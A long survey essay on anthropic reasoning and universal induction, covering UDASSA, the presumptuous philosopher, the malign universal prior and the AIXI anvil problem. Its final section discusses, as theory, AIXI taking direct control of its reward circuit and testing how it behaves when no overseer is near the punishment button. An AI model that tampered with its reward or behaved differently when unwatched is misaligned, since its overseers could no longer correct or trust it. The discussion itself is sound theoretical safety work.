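In 2005, Hal Finney gave the theory a metaphysics. He assumed that only patterns of information exist, and that a pattern's weight is the fraction of all possible programs that print it. *Summary of UDASSA*, a web version of the same text, describes moments of consciousness so short that nothing perceptibly changes within them. On this view, an observer should treat their present moment as a random selection from all such moments, with heavier ones more likely. Exact copies of a moment add to its weight. Finney strongly suspected that most of a human moment's weight comes from programs with two parts, one that creates a universe and one that selects the observer.

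He admitted that his rule, "You are more likely to be a high measure information object", seems to imply that you might be a table or the number 3. He responded by considering only patterns of roughly our own nature and complexity. This is reasonable in practice, but it brings back the question of what counts as an observer, which Dai's version had made less important.

In April 2011 the computer scientist Paul Christiano published much the same idea in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*. Issa Rice, whose wiki page *UDASSA* collects the history, thinks Christiano reinvented it independently. Dai commented that the idea had been his own main approach until he gave it up, and Christiano edited the post to credit him. Nine days later Christiano defended the theory at greater length. He wrote that it had serious shortcomings but was the only framework he would feel comfortable using for a real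 decision.

One of his reasons was that the universe may be infinite and contain infinitely many copies of each of us. Infinitely many copies cannot have equal probabilities that add up to one. Addresses solve this because distant copies take more bits to specify and so get less weight. In one standard code, the number 1 takes one bit, 2 and 3 take three bits each, 4 to 7 take five bits each, and so on. The first copy then has a weight of 1/2, the next two share 1/4, the next four share 1/8, and the weights of all the copies add up to exactly 1.

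Christiano also considered a simulated mind on a computer two atoms thick, which someone could split into two working computers, each one atom thick. If two thin computers count for more than one thick one, then splitting the machine creates something of moral importance, and it is hard to say exactly when this happens. UDASSA avoids the problem because the thick computer already has two addresses, one for each layer, and splitting it doesn't change their number. The drawback is that a mind on the thick computer counts twice as much as the same mind on a thin one.

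His remaining reason came from quantum mechanics. He argued that the procedure for picking out an observer can include the usual rule for the probabilities of measurement results, but he didn't claim to have derived that rule.

### Carlsmith's objections

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote a long critique of UDASSA. He accepted that universal induction might be a good model of ideal reasoning but doubted that it helps much with questions about observers.

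He first addressed the assumption that the shortest program for someone's experiences has one part that describes the world and another that gives the person's address in it. Supporters had offered little argument for this, and a program that combines the two might be shorter. For example, an address could reuse the text of the world program as a set of coordinates. Whoever was at those coordinates would then have an unusually short address for reasons unrelated to her.

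Even if the division holds, it has strange results. Carlsmith imagines many identical people in numbered rooms, whose addresses contain the room number in binary. His universal machine reads three symbols instead of two, so each extra digit divides the weight by three. Room 10 is 1010 in binary, which is three digits longer than room 1, so the person in room 1 is 27 times as probable as the person in room 10.

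He turns this into a bet. Someone wakes up once in room 1 and once in room 2, with no memory of any other awakening. The number 2 is 10 in binary, one digit longer than 1, so she gives room 1 a probability of 75 per cent. She can accept a deal that pays her $30 if she is in room 1 and costs her $70 if she is in room 2. The deal is worth 0.75 × $30 − 0.25 × $70 = $5 to her on average, so she takes it both times she wakes and loses $40 each time the experiment is run.

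A defender could reply that adding up the money this way counts the two awakenings equally, which is the point in dispute. But the defender then needs a reason to count them unequally, and the length of a room number doesn't seem to be one. Some supporters treat the weights as measures of how much they care about each person rather than as probabilities. Carlsmith grants that this would make the theory somewhat less strange if someone could work it out, since people can care about arbitrary things. But he finds it ethically dubious to care less about someone's suffering because her location is harder to write down.

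Another reply is that room numbers are an oversimplified example and the real differences between addresses may be small. Carlsmith agrees that the shortest address probably doesn't use room numbers, but he sees no reason to expect smaller penalties from whatever it does use. Anyone who wants ordinary probabilities over infinitely many copies has to give some copies more probability than others, but this is harder to defend when the copies are two people in neighbouring rooms.

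Carlsmith's more damaging objection is that nobody knows what the theory implies, because nobody knows what the shortest addresses are. Rice gives the example of Sleeping Beauty in his notes on *UDASSA*. If the three awakenings have equally long addresses, the probability of heads is 1/3. But the first bit of the address might record how the coin landed, with a second bit for the day needed only after tails. Heads then has a weight of 1/2 and each tails awakening has 1/4, so the probability of heads is 1/2. Rice couldn't tell which version is right. He also noticed that if the three awakenings are exactly alike, a single string describes them all. UDASSA gives that string a weight, but the weight is not yet a probability for the coin.

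The result about thick computers is just as uncertain. It assumes that addresses point to places where there are atoms, but an address might point to a whole computer, and then thickness wouldn't matter. An address could also locate the computer at an early time and then track it. If the computer lost a layer of atoms, the same instructions would keep tracking it, and the mind inside would keep nearly all its weight. If the computer split in two, the address would need an extra bit to specify which half to track. In the original version, moving to a thin computer and a coin flip that might shut the simulation down would both halve the weight of someone on the thick computer. Dai tested this version by asking whether she would really be indifferent between the two, when only the coin flip could kill her.

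Rice applied the theory to a stranger case, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson credits to his former student Andy Drucker. Someone runs an encrypted simulation of a brain and hides the only key in another galaxy. The computation looks like random noise to anyone without the key. Rice argues that a program could still extract the mind, because the program simulates the whole universe and can find the key. Destroying the key wouldn't prevent this, since the program could read it from an earlier time. But the address would have to locate both the computer and the key, so the mind's weight would depend on where the key was hidden.

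Carlsmith also wondered why, on this theory, he is not a quark, since a particle should be easier to pick out in the language of physics than a stream of human experience. The physicist Travis Garrett had raised a similar question in cosmology. In *The Observer Class Hypothesis* (2011), he argues that we should understand why we exist as observers at all before asking what a typical observer sees. Carlsmith concedes that other theories of self-location don't answer this question either. They assume that we are observers, whereas UDASSA offers a way to calculate the answer but seems to get it wrong.

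Some supporters reply that the universal prior gives some weight to every way of assigning addresses, so a person who starts with the wrong one can learn from experience, as the observers who split repeatedly do. Carlsmith answers that anyone can spread their confidence over several theories of self-location and learn in the same way without UDASSA.

### What to expect after copying

Christiano wanted UDASSA to support thoughts like "I have a 50 per cent chance of remaining me and a 50 per cent chance of becoming my copy". Dai told him that it doesn't. UDASSA assigns weights to separate moments of experience but does not specify which later moments are the future of which earlier ones.

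In Dai's example, a machine copies Anna at time 0 and then copies the copy at time 1, so there are three people at time 2. Before the first copying, Anna wants to know her chance of being the original at time 2. If the three people's moments at time 2 have equal weight, the answer seems to be 1/3. If she goes one step at a time, she has a 1/2 chance of remaining the original at time 0, and the second copying doesn't affect the original, so the answer is 1/2. UDASSA gives the three weights but doesn't determine which answer is right. Dai thought that a consistent supporter of UDASSA should say that there is no such thing as "remaining me" or "becoming my copy".

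Dai had noticed the gap in 1998, when he wrote that a probability for "I will observe X" requires a separate theory of identity. He put off looking for one. He didn't think such probabilities were real predictions, because people can only test them against their present experience and memories.

Ordinary universal induction does connect moments, because its data are a single growing string. An address that follows one person through time needs one bit at each fork. The original's address takes one bit, for the first copying, and the other two people's addresses take two bits each, one for each copying. The resulting weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 support the step-by-step answer. But an address could also point directly to one of the three people at time 2, and then the weights would be equal again.

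The physicist Markus Müller bases a theory on the connection between moments. His *Law without law* (2017) starts from the single postulate that universal induction determines the chances of what any observer sees next. A string of bits represents the observer's state, and the theory gives the probability of each possible next state. Müller doesn't assume an external world, whereas in Hutter's theory the observer is a computable process inside an objective world.

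He tries to explain why there seems to be one. According to his shorter account, *Could the physical world be emergent instead of fundamental* (2017), observers sometimes come across a computable regularity in their experience by chance. Short programs that continue the regularity then have most of the weight, so it tends to persist, and to the observer it looks like a world with simple probabilistic laws. Müller also claims that the theory predicts some basic features of quantum physics, and that it provides a test, in principle, for when a simulated observer has a point of view of its own, though the test might be hard to apply.

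Müller would prefer a version in which the chances depend only on the observer's present state, but he says he doesn't know how to construct one. The Sleeping Beauty problem shows why this matters. On Tuesday her state is the same as on Monday, but her history includes an extra day that she can't remember. A theory that uses her history may give her different chances on the two days, and she can't tell which apply.

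*Embodied observations from an intrinsic perspective can entail quantum dynamics* (2020) expresses doubt that Müller's approach, as it stands, can produce the full mathematics of quantum theory. It also questions whether his theory really takes the first-person view, since a string that represents an observer's state looks like a description by an outside scientist whom the theory leaves out. Müller acknowledges that the theory has a solipsistic flavour.

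### Choosing for every copy at once

Dai's own solution was to stop asking which observer one is. In *no need for anthropic reasoning* (February 2001), he suggested that a person could decide by considering what would happen if every instance of her made the same choice. He compared this with a machine that has a goal but no consciousness, which can use a theory of the universe to pursue its goal without working out which conscious being it is likely to be.

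He gave his main argument against UDASSA six years later. In Dai (2007), *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, a mad scientist has uploaded you into a computer you can't escape. He rolls a fair ten-sided die and asks whether it landed on 0. If you answer correctly, he will support your family. But if the die lands on 0, he makes 90 more copies of you before you answer, and all the copies give the same answer.

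Across the ten equally likely rolls there are 100 instances of you, 91 after a 0 and 9 after the other results. If each instance has equal weight, you should be 91 per cent sure that the die landed on 0. Dai would still answer "no", because that answer supports his family after nine of the ten possible rolls, and the number of copies makes no difference to what he cares about.

If the scientist instead paid each copy a dollar for a correct answer, answering "yes" would earn $91 on one roll in ten, an average of $9.10 per roll, and answering "no" would earn an average of $0.90. Someone who wanted the most money for all the copies together should now answer "yes", although nothing about the die or the copies has changed.

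Readers who commented on a repost, *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*, defended the theory. One argued that 91 per cent may be the right probability, provided you remember that the family is paid once per universe, not once per copy. Another suggested that the universal prior would give a roll of 0 a probability of only 1/10, because it takes about log₂ 90 ≈ 6.5 extra bits to say which copy you are. The extra bits divide the weight of that result among its copies, as in the version of Sleeping Beauty where heads gets 1/2. Both replies are fair, but they support Dai's larger point, because a reasoner who must correct for the number of payments anyway can work from the payments and the die alone.

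Dai went on to develop updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses how to act without first working out which observer it probably is. In one version, the agent compares rules that assign an action to every possible observation, and follows the rule with the best consequences overall. Suppose someone copies you, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and pays each $10 if they choose different letters without talking to each other. Copies who follow the rule "choose A if your number is 1 and B if it is 2" win the money. Copies who only consider how likely they are to be in each position have no reason to prefer either letter.

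Sleeping Beauty can also decide how much to bet without choosing a single probability for heads. Suppose that each time she wakes up she can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. If every ticket counts, she buys one ticket after heads and two after tails, so she breaks even at a price of 2/3 of a dollar. If only one ticket counts per experiment, she breaks even at 1/2. We would expect the first price from someone who gives heads a probability of 1/3, and the second from someone who gives it 1/2.

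The agent still needs weights for the possible worlds. In the second part of his 2007 argument, Dai pointed out that there are infinitely many universal machines and no known reason to treat any one machine's weights as objective. He argued that if nobody is drawing observers at random, the weights don't need to be objective and can simply express how much a person cares about each outcome.

As Dai acknowledged, this turns many questions about observers into questions about values. Some people find that unsatisfying. Someone who was copied many times would remember some frequency of results, and might reasonably want to know beforehand what frequency to expect. Dai thought UDASSA was flawed but more intuitive than what should replace it. He wasn't sure any human could practise the more general kind of rationality, even after accepting the argument for it.

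## Choosing between a small world and a large one

An agent who never asks which observer she is still has to decide how much weight to give each possible world. People disagree about whether a world deserves more weight because it has more observers.

Bostrom (2000), in *Observational Selection Effects and Probability*, tests this with a story set in the year 2100. Physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates, which they consider about equally plausible. Both describe a finite universe, with 10^24 observers in the small theory and 10^36, a trillion times as many, in the large one. The physicists plan a simple experiment that will refute one of the theories. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because the large theory is already about a trillion times more likely to be true. Bostrom calls this character the presumptuous philosopher and doubts the argument.

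### Self-indication and self-sampling

The philosopher relies on the self-indication assumption, under which your own existence is evidence for worlds with many observers. In Bostrom's formal version, you multiply the prior probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers it implies, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. With equal priors, the odds become 10^24 to 10^36, or one to a trillion.

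Bostrom prefers the self-sampling assumption, which tells you to reason as if you were a random sample from the observers who actually exist. *Another presumptuous philosopher* (Haggstrom, 2022) describes how someone who accepts it updates. She starts with a prior about the physical world that doesn't favor worlds for having more observers. She then updates on the body and place she finds herself in, as if she were a random member of the class of relevant observers. If all she knows is that she is an observer, this is certain under both theories, so the odds stay even.

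Bostrom objects that self-indication treats you as a draw from all possible observers, when only actual observers ever consider themselves a sample of anything. He also rejects what it implies in a case where God tosses a coin that favours tails by ten thousand to one, then creates one person after tails or a million people after heads. Under self-indication, someone who wakes up knowing only this must multiply the odds of heads by a million, which makes heads a hundred times more likely than tails.

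Self-sampling can produce equally large shifts. Suppose you learn your place in the order of birth of all observers, and it falls within the first 10^24. A random observer has that exact place with probability 1/10^24 under the small theory and 1/10^36 under the large one, so the small theory is now a trillion times more likely. The doomsday argument applies the same reasoning to our early place in the order of human births, and concludes that humanity will probably end sooner than we would otherwise expect. Self-indication favors the large theory by the same factor of a trillion, so accepting both assumptions makes the two theories equally likely again. Bostrom accepts this cancellation, but says that if he had to choose, he would rather accept the doomsday conclusion than self-indication. *The unpresumptuous philosopher* seems right to argue that both sides are equally presumptuous, so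 a large shift in probability can't count against only one of them.

### Eighty bits against 120

Universal induction contains neither assumption, but a program that simulates a whole world needs an address to pick out your experiences. Suppose the two theories are equally long, and an address is a fixed-length number giving an observer's position on a list of all observers. The address then takes about 80 bits in the small world, because 2^80 is about 1.2 × 10^24, and about 120 bits in the large one.

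If every observer shares your evidence, the small world has about 2^80 addresses that match it, each with a weight of 2^−80, and the large world has about 2^120, each with a weight of 2^−120. The weights add up to 1 in each world, so this favors neither theory, and the presumptuous philosopher is wrong to prefer the large world. If only one observer in each world has your evidence, the small world has a weight of 2^−80 and the large world 2^−120, so the large world loses 40 bits relative to the small one, a factor of about a trillion. In both cases, a world's weight equals the fraction of its observers who share your evidence. Self-sampling gives the same result if its reference class includes everyone on the list.

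If both theories leave the details of history to chance, the large theory can make up for the 40 bits it loses to a longer address. Your evidence includes everything you have ever sensed, so an exact duplicate would be rare even among 10^36 observers. A world with a trillion times as many observers has about a trillion times the chance of containing exactly your life, as long as that chance is still small, and this offsets the longer address. The loss remains when both theories guarantee exactly one observer with your evidence, as when all you know is your place in the order of birth.

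### How the address is written

*The Presumptuous Philosopher, self-locating information, and Solomonoff induction* reaches a different answer by using a different kind of address. In this post, an engineer who uses universal induction argues with the philosopher. The engineer numbers the copies of you in ordinary binary, so copy n takes about log n bits and has a weight of 1/n. The sum of these weights grows only as the logarithm of the number of copies, so a world with a trillion copies comes out about 28 times as likely as a world with one. If the large world still has a trillion times as many copies but the small one has ten, the ratio falls below ten. If the small one has a trillion, the ratio is about two. The post leaves open whether the problem is with universal induction or the calculation.

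Commenters replied that the engineer's calculation left out a way to mark where each binary number ends, which is necessary when the numbers have different lengths. If each of a trillion copies has a fixed 40-bit address, the advantage of having more copies cancels. If small numbers keep their shorter addresses, every address needs extra bits to mark its length. The weights then add up to a finite total however many copies there are, so extra copies can bring only a limited advantage.

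Addresses of varying length also change the result for a single observer. Suppose the only person with your evidence is number 1,000 on the list in both worlds. In the code described earlier, where the number 1 takes one bit and 2 and 3 take three bits each, her address takes 19 bits in either world, so the large world is no longer penalized.

An address can also give a position in space. If observers are equally dense everywhere, three more bits cover eight times the volume and eight times as many people, so addresses lengthen with population as they do on a list. But if the large world's extra observers were packed into the same volume as the small world's, their addresses would be no longer than those in the small world, and there would be a trillion times as many of them. Universal induction would then lead to the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion. Christiano relied on a similar effect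 in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*, where extra copies of a brain make its thoughts easier to specify.

| Kind of address | Everyone has your evidence | One observer in each world has it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-length number on a list | Even | Small world ahead by 40 bits |
| Number that marks its own end | Almost even | Even, if her number is the same |
| Position, large world more spacious | Even | Small world ahead by 40 bits |
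| Position, large world more crowded | Large world ahead by 40 bits | Even |

One commenter doubted that crowding matters in practice, because theories that fit our local observations can't differ much in how many neighbours we have. This argument works for people on planets, but simulated people could run side by side without noticing one another.

The universal prior includes programs that use each of these kinds of address, and it gives the most weight to the shortest programs. Which ones are shortest depends on the physics and on the universal machine. The calculation contains no premise about what sort of observer you should expect to be, so its answer to the presumptuous philosopher problem comes from a convention for writing addresses, whereas Bostrom gives arguments for self-sampling.

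### Three deals in chocolate

Few readers of the engineer's dialogue took the philosopher's side, which surprised its author, who predicted that universal induction would behave perversely in decisions about copying. *Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher* gives an example. Omega, a powerful being common in decision puzzles, tosses a coin and copies you if it lands one way. You can't tell whether you have been copied. Each copy needs one more bit of address than an uncopied person, so you give probability 1/2 to being uncopied and 1/4 to being each copy.

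Omega then offers everyone three deals. Everyone knows that it will shoot one particular copy after the second deal.

| Deal | Uncopied person | Copy who is shot | Copy who survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the coin toss | +2 bars | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| Just before the shooting | 0 | +1 | −0.5 |
| After the shooting | −2 | none | +2.1 |
| Total | 0 | −0.9 | −0.3 |

The deal after the coin toss is worth 1/2 × 2 − 1/2 × 1.9 = 0.05 bars on average, so you accept it. You also accept the next deal, because you are equally likely to be either copy and it doubles the chocolate. The post argues that after the shooting, specifying the survivor no longer takes an extra bit, so being uncopied and being the survivor are equally probable. The last deal is then also worth 0.05 bars on average. If you accept all three deals, both copies lose chocolate and nobody gains anything.

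A commenter replied that the probabilities after the shooting are wrong. Learning that you weren't shot rules out a possibility with probability 1/4, which leaves 2/3 for being uncopied and 1/3 for being the survivor. You would then lose about 0.63 bars on average by taking the last deal, so you refuse it. The post's author answered that a program might pick you out by a description that only one living person fits, without needing an extra bit. The commenters replied that the dead copy is still part of the simulated history, so a program that picks out whoever is alive after a certain time has to specify that time, which also takes bits.

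Another commenter considered the case where addresses are coordinates. Copying you then creates a second place to point to, so you should think it twice as likely that you were copied as that you weren't. You would then turn down the deal offered just after the coin toss.

Both replies work because each person keeps the same weight throughout. Someone who reasons this way can't be led through all three deals, because deals that are each worth something on average can't add up to a package in which nobody gains. The author eventually suggested that a survivor everyone knows about in advance, such as the copy numbered 0, might be easy to specify even before the shooting, in which case that copy would have had a high weight all along.

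Defenders of universal induction disagreed about which deal an agent using it would refuse, so the example shows how hard the theory is to apply. It doesn't show that such an agent would give away chocolate. One defender added that universal induction is meant only for prediction, and that AIXI would have no reason to trade on behalf of its copies.

### Worlds without end

Bostrom's formula for self-indication leaves out worlds above some finite size, which is necessary to ensure that the probabilities can add up to one. Suppose that worlds with 2, 4, 8 and more observers have prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Multiplying each probability by the number of observers gives 1 every time, and an endless series of 1s can't be rescaled to a total of one. The problem is worse with the universal prior, because a program of a few thousand bits can create 3^^^3 observers. Its prior weight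 might be 2^−5,000, but multiplying that by 3^^^3 would make it far outweigh every ordinary world.

Self-sampling uses the fraction of observers who see a given thing, and in an infinite world that fraction depends on the order in which we count them. If people who see red and people who see blue alternate along an endless row, half of them seem to see red. But if we list the same people with two who see blue for every one who sees red, only a third seem to see red.

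Universal induction gives a definite answer because it gives less weight to remote observers, whose addresses are longer. If addresses are numbers that mark their own end, all the observers after roughly the first 10^24 together have only about 2^−80 of the total weight. An infinite world is then hardly more probable than a finite one of that size. In the discussion of the chocolate deals, one commenter favoured universal induction because every other approach seemed to lead to crazy beliefs about infinite worlds.

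The drawback is the same as with the numbered rooms, but far more extreme. Observer number 2^1000 might have a 30-bit address, while most observers near her on the list would need about a thousand bits, so she would have about 2^970 times their weight.

Being conspicuous also shortens an observer's address. In another commenter's example, a single human lives among 3^^^3 paperclips. A short program could find her by searching for places with more hydrogen than iron, so the size of her world doesn't lengthen her address. But if Omega made 10^100 copies of the only person in an empty universe, each copy's address would grow by a hundred decimal digits, or about 332 bits.

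Such differences might also help with a problem in cosmology. In a large enough universe, matter would sometimes come together by chance to form a brain with exactly your memories. If these freak observers vastly outnumber ordinary people who share your evidence, counting observers equally suggests that you are one of them. Universal induction could avoid this conclusion if a person on a planet is much easier to locate than a brain in empty space, but nobody has worked out the addresses to check whether that is true.

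### Simulated observers

Christiano worried that the easiest observers to locate might be simulated ones. A universe with very simple laws could contain a civilization that lasts long enough to learn about the universal prior. Its members might find a spot in their world that has an especially short description, and write there exactly what a camera on Earth has recorded. One program can then produce the camera's data by simulating our physics and finding the camera, and another by simulating the simpler universe and reading that spot. If the second program is shorter, it has most of the weight.

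This makes no difference to predictions while the simulators copy the camera faithfully. But they could change the data at any point, and the universal predictor would then expect whatever they chose to write next. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* quotes Christiano as saying that the simulators want to control the parts of the universal prior that someone is using for important decisions. In *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*, Christiano retells the worry as a story about people who come to believe they live in the imagination of someone thinking about the universal prior.

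The simulators can't succeed by imitating everything. Nobody knows how many bits it takes to describe their universe and the spot where they write, but suppose it takes 300. If they imitated every possible stream of data in proportion to its prior weight, they would add only 2^−300 of the weight that each stream already has. To do better, they must concentrate on streams that matter to someone's decisions. They add more weight than those streams already have only if the streams together hold less than 2^−300 of the total prior weight, and even then they have to guess which spot a short program would read.

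*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a different objection. The universal prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a computable universe can't use it or simulate anyone who does. This is true if "use" means "calculate exactly", but the simulators might manage with rough estimates of what has a short description, which is also how people on Earth discuss the prior. The objection is stronger as a reason to doubt the danger in practice, because any predictor that people could run would have to limit computing time, and a limit would probably exclude programs that simulate the whole history of a civilization.

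### What rival theories pay

Defenders of universal induction can reply that every theory of self-location has some comparable drawback. A large world may lose 40 bits because of addresses, but it loses the same amount under self-sampling when your exact place in the order of birth has a probability of one in 10^36 instead of one in 10^24.

*Self-locating priors, primary intensions, and cosmological measures* discusses an example from the physicist Sean Carroll in which this penalty looks absurd. Suppose a theory predicts that intelligent lizards near the star Tau Ceti vastly outnumber humans. A random observer would then almost certainly be a lizard. You are not a lizard, so it seems you can reject the theory without observing Tau Ceti. If there were a million lizards for each human, the theory would lose about 20 bits for the same reason when each observer is given an address on a single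 list.

The statistician Radford Neal proposed avoiding both assumptions. As Tomasik describes it, you condition on all your evidence by asking how likely each theory makes it that someone with that evidence exists. If duplicates are rare, a world with a trillion times as many observers is about a trillion times as likely to contain such a person, so this method leads to the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion. In a large enough universe, freak observers make it almost certain under every theory of physics that someone has your evidence, so your evidence can't help you choose between the theories.

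Universal induction has a guarantee that these rivals lack. According to a tag page on *UDASSA*, evidence can favour another rule for sampling observers only by a factor that depends on that rule's complexity. If the rule takes 200 bits to state, evidence can favour it by at most about 200 bits. This is the dominance argument again, and it is useful when evidence keeps arriving. But the dispute over the presumptuous philosopher involves only about 40 bits, so a guarantee that allows an error of 200 bits can't settle it. The guarantee also doesn't cover self-indication over worlds of unlimited size, because the weights it assigns to those worlds have no finite total.

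Tomasik at first concluded that a proper account of self-location was not yet possible. He later decided that you should think of yourself as all your copies at once and choose between theories by their ordinary prior probabilities. The small and large theories would then remain equally probable until the physicists ran their experiment. He also argued that altruists have a reason to act as if the world is large, because a larger world has more copies of them making the same choice and more lives for them to improve.

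## An anvil above the predictor's own computer

Suppose someone builds AIXI, connects it to a robot and rewards it for scientific discoveries. It makes so many that its builder lets it design its own experiments. It then drops an anvil on the computer it is running on to see what happens.

Yudkowsky called this the anvil problem. Rob Bensinger, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made it the main example in a series of posts about what universal induction leaves out. Bensinger (2020) collects the posts in *Naturalized Induction* and states the problem they raise, which is how to build a prediction method that treats the reasoner, its data and its conclusions as physical parts of the world. AIXI has no hypothesis in which the anvil destroys the reasoner, and Bensinger argues that no amount of computing power would supply one.

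### Where the boundary sits

Bensinger calls a reasoner Cartesian if it treats its own computations as having no location in the world. The name comes from René Descartes, who held that minds and bodies are different substances. The Cartesian boundary is the assumption that the reasoner is separate from its world and interacts with it only through fixed inputs and outputs.

AIXI's definition contains this assumption. Each hypothesis is a program that reads the agent's actions from one tape and writes observations and rewards on another. No such program can alter the agent's policy. A program can simulate an anvil flattening a computer exactly like the one in the robot. But if the program keeps writing afterward, it reads another action at the next step, and AIXI plans as if the undamaged policy will choose that action.

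*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating him. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls such agents "dualistic" and contrasts them with embedded agents, which are smaller than their environment and made of the same kind of parts.

AIXI also can't have a complete hypothesis about its own computer. AIXI considers only computable hypotheses and is itself uncomputable, so no evidence could lead it to conclude that AIXI exists. Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, considers only decision programs of up to l bits that run for at most t steps per action. Its running time is roughly t × 2^l, which for l = 1,000 is more than 10^300 steps. AIXItl is also longer than l bits, so it doesn't fit in its own hypothesis class either.

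AIXI's predictions about the anvil depend on where its hypotheses connect the tapes to the simulated world. Suppose the robot's camera and motors are on one side of the room and the computer is on the other, with cables between them. One program might read its pictures from the camera and feed the actions in at the motors. Neither passes through the simulated computer, so after the anvil crushes it, the pictures keep coming and the actions still move the motors. A different program might connect both tapes at the computer's sockets. When the anvil crushes the sockets, the pictures stop and the actions have no effect.

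Both programs fit everything AIXI has observed, because a working cable carries the same signal at both ends. Until something goes wrong with the computer, the programs' weights differ only because their lengths differ, and the program that forecasts correctly is not guaranteed to be the shorter one.

### Death, upgrades and the reward circuit

Bensinger makes the stronger claim that universal induction will never strongly expect its data to end. He first argued that the hypothesis class leaves out data that end, but the usual definition includes programs that stop producing output. His other argument is that a program that stops at the anvil needs an extra instruction. If the instruction took 20 bits, the program would have about a millionth of the weight of one that printed the same history and then kept printing. AIXI could never have seen the instruction take effect, so the program couldn't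 have made up for those 20 bits by predicting past data better.

Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, continues the argument as a dialogue between Rob, who speaks for him and Yudkowsky, and Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI. Xia points out that after 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, a good predictor should expect 2 and then perhaps an endless run of 0s. Rob agrees, but says that a lifetime of experience doesn't look like a countdown. Every earlier run of 0s has ended in a 1, and every earlier punishment has stopped. He says the hypothesis of death would look to AIXI like the idea that the universe will end if you make toast, after a morning when the toaster has burned you in several implausible ways.

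This seems right about programs that have "stop" added as a special rule, but less convincing about programs that simulate physics. In the program that connects its tapes at the sockets, the pictures end because the simulated anvil breaks the simulated sockets, so the program needs no separate instruction to stop them. Whether such programs have most of the weight depends on their lengths, which nobody has calculated.

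Damage short of death causes a similar problem. AIXI can predict what a sensor pointed at its memory chips will show, but it always expects its future actions to follow from complete and accurate memories. It can't represent the possibility that a magnet near the chips will make it forget. For the same reason, Bensinger argues, it can't see why a better processor would help it think.

Bensinger also published anonymous comments from three AIXI researchers. One answered that AIXI needs no upgrade because it runs on an imaginary chip that can already compute the uncomputable, and that AIXI could still learn to improve the rest of the robot. This is a good defence of the ideal agent, but a real machine would only approximate AIXI. A faster processor would change that machine's choices, and its hypotheses would not include this effect.

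Bensinger's remaining complaint is about AIXI's goal, which is the reward that appears on its tape. If AIXI learns that the voltage in a certain circuit predicts that reward better than anything else, it will try to control the circuit directly. This is a problem for anyone who wanted the discoveries, though, as Bensinger says, it isn't a mistake by AIXI's own standards. A commenter on his dialogue replied that this fault comes from the choice of goal, and that an agent could have goals about its model of the world instead. Alex Mennen had already proposed a version of AIXI along those lines, which keeps universal induction and the boundary but no longer has the reward on the tape as its goal.

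### Bridge hypotheses

Bensinger's remedy is to let the reasoner be uncertain about how its experiences connect to matter. A bridge hypothesis is a rule linking a physical state to an experience, such as "I see red when the first colour sensor in my camera has a high voltage."

Suppose a technician swaps the wires from the robot's red and blue sensors during the night. In the morning, tomatoes and fire engines look blue. One explanation is that the objects have changed colour. The other is that the link between sensors and experiences has changed. If each object's colour change takes 10 bits to describe and the swap takes 25 bits once, then after five objects the swap explanation is 25 bits shorter, which favours it by about 34 million to one. A reasoner with bridge hypotheses can also study the wires to predict how a swap would change its experiences.

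AIXI has what *The Problem with AIXI* calls a bridge axiom, a fixed rule that its experiences are whatever the true program prints. It can't represent the hypothesis that its experience of the number 4 is a particular pattern of bits in a simulated chip.

But AIXI can handle the swapped wires. One of its programs simulates the robot, reads the signal at the far end of the wires, and includes the technician's visit as an ordinary event. A reader of *The Problem with AIXI* argued more generally that if a naturalistic method of induction is a computer program, AIXI's hypothesis class already includes it. The reader also doubted that bridge hypotheses solve anything, because they don't mark either end of the bridge as the reasoner's self.

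In the dialogue, Rob answers that universal induction gives more weight to a program only for predicting past data well. For every program that reasons correctly about its own hardware, there may be simpler ones that make the same predictions about the past but different ones about what happens after an unprecedented injury. The log-loss bound doesn't rule out a fatal mistake, because it allows a computable rival with a weight of 2^−1,000 to beat the predictor by up to 1,000 bits, and a single such mistake might account for only 20 of them.

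A reasoner could try to do without bridge hypotheses by treating its experiences as plain facts about objects. Bensinger warns that this leads to errors like concluding from a sweet taste that the thing itself is sweet, whoever tastes it. Such a reasoner would have to conclude that the tomatoes had turned blue.

Some readers suggested instead using updateless decision theory, in which an agent judges whole rules for acting by their consequences. Such an agent may not need a separate belief about which chip produces its experiences. Yudkowsky thought this might solve one part of the problem, but objected that the theory doesn't specify how to weigh the possible universes, how to recognise one's own calculation inside one of them, or how to reason about a universe too large to simulate. Recognising one's own calculation serves much the same purpose as a bridge hypothesis.

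### Learning from small injuries

Toddlers don't understand death either, and most survive because adults watch them. One commenter on Bensinger's dialogue wrote that his own children would have maimed or killed themselves without such precautions. Bensinger agreed that a better theory of the self wouldn't protect an agent that had no data. He thought the important question was whether AIXI would ever come to understand death, as children eventually do.

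Xia proposes to raise it with rewards. The programmers could lower the reward a little whenever the robot lifts an anvil, and raise it when the robot backs away from a volcano. Rob objects that AIXI would learn to avoid whatever the programmers consider dangerous, and they may overlook an unfamiliar threat. Small punishments also wouldn't rule out a large reward at the bottom of a cliff, and AIXI might jump to look for it. AIXI would also notice that punishments come only when someone's hand is near the button, so it would have a reason to test what happens when nobody is there. Xia then suggests putting AIXI through a simulated hell before the robot's "birth", so that it expects to return there if the robot's body breaks. Rob replies that AIXI may discover this belief is false if it is free to test it, and that a belief too frightening to test may distort many other decisions.

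Another commenter on Bensinger's dialogue imagined AIXI running on several machines in different cities, all sharing their data. Each time someone destroys a machine, AIXI stops seeing and acting in that city. After a few losses, it could predict what would happen if the last machine were destroyed. This is an example of the countdown that Xia described, with the number of remaining cities in place of 12, 10, 8. A critic wondered why AIXI would care that it could no longer see some cities. The commenter replied that if losing machines never made its goals harder to reach, even a reasoner that understood its own hardware would have no reason to protect the machines.

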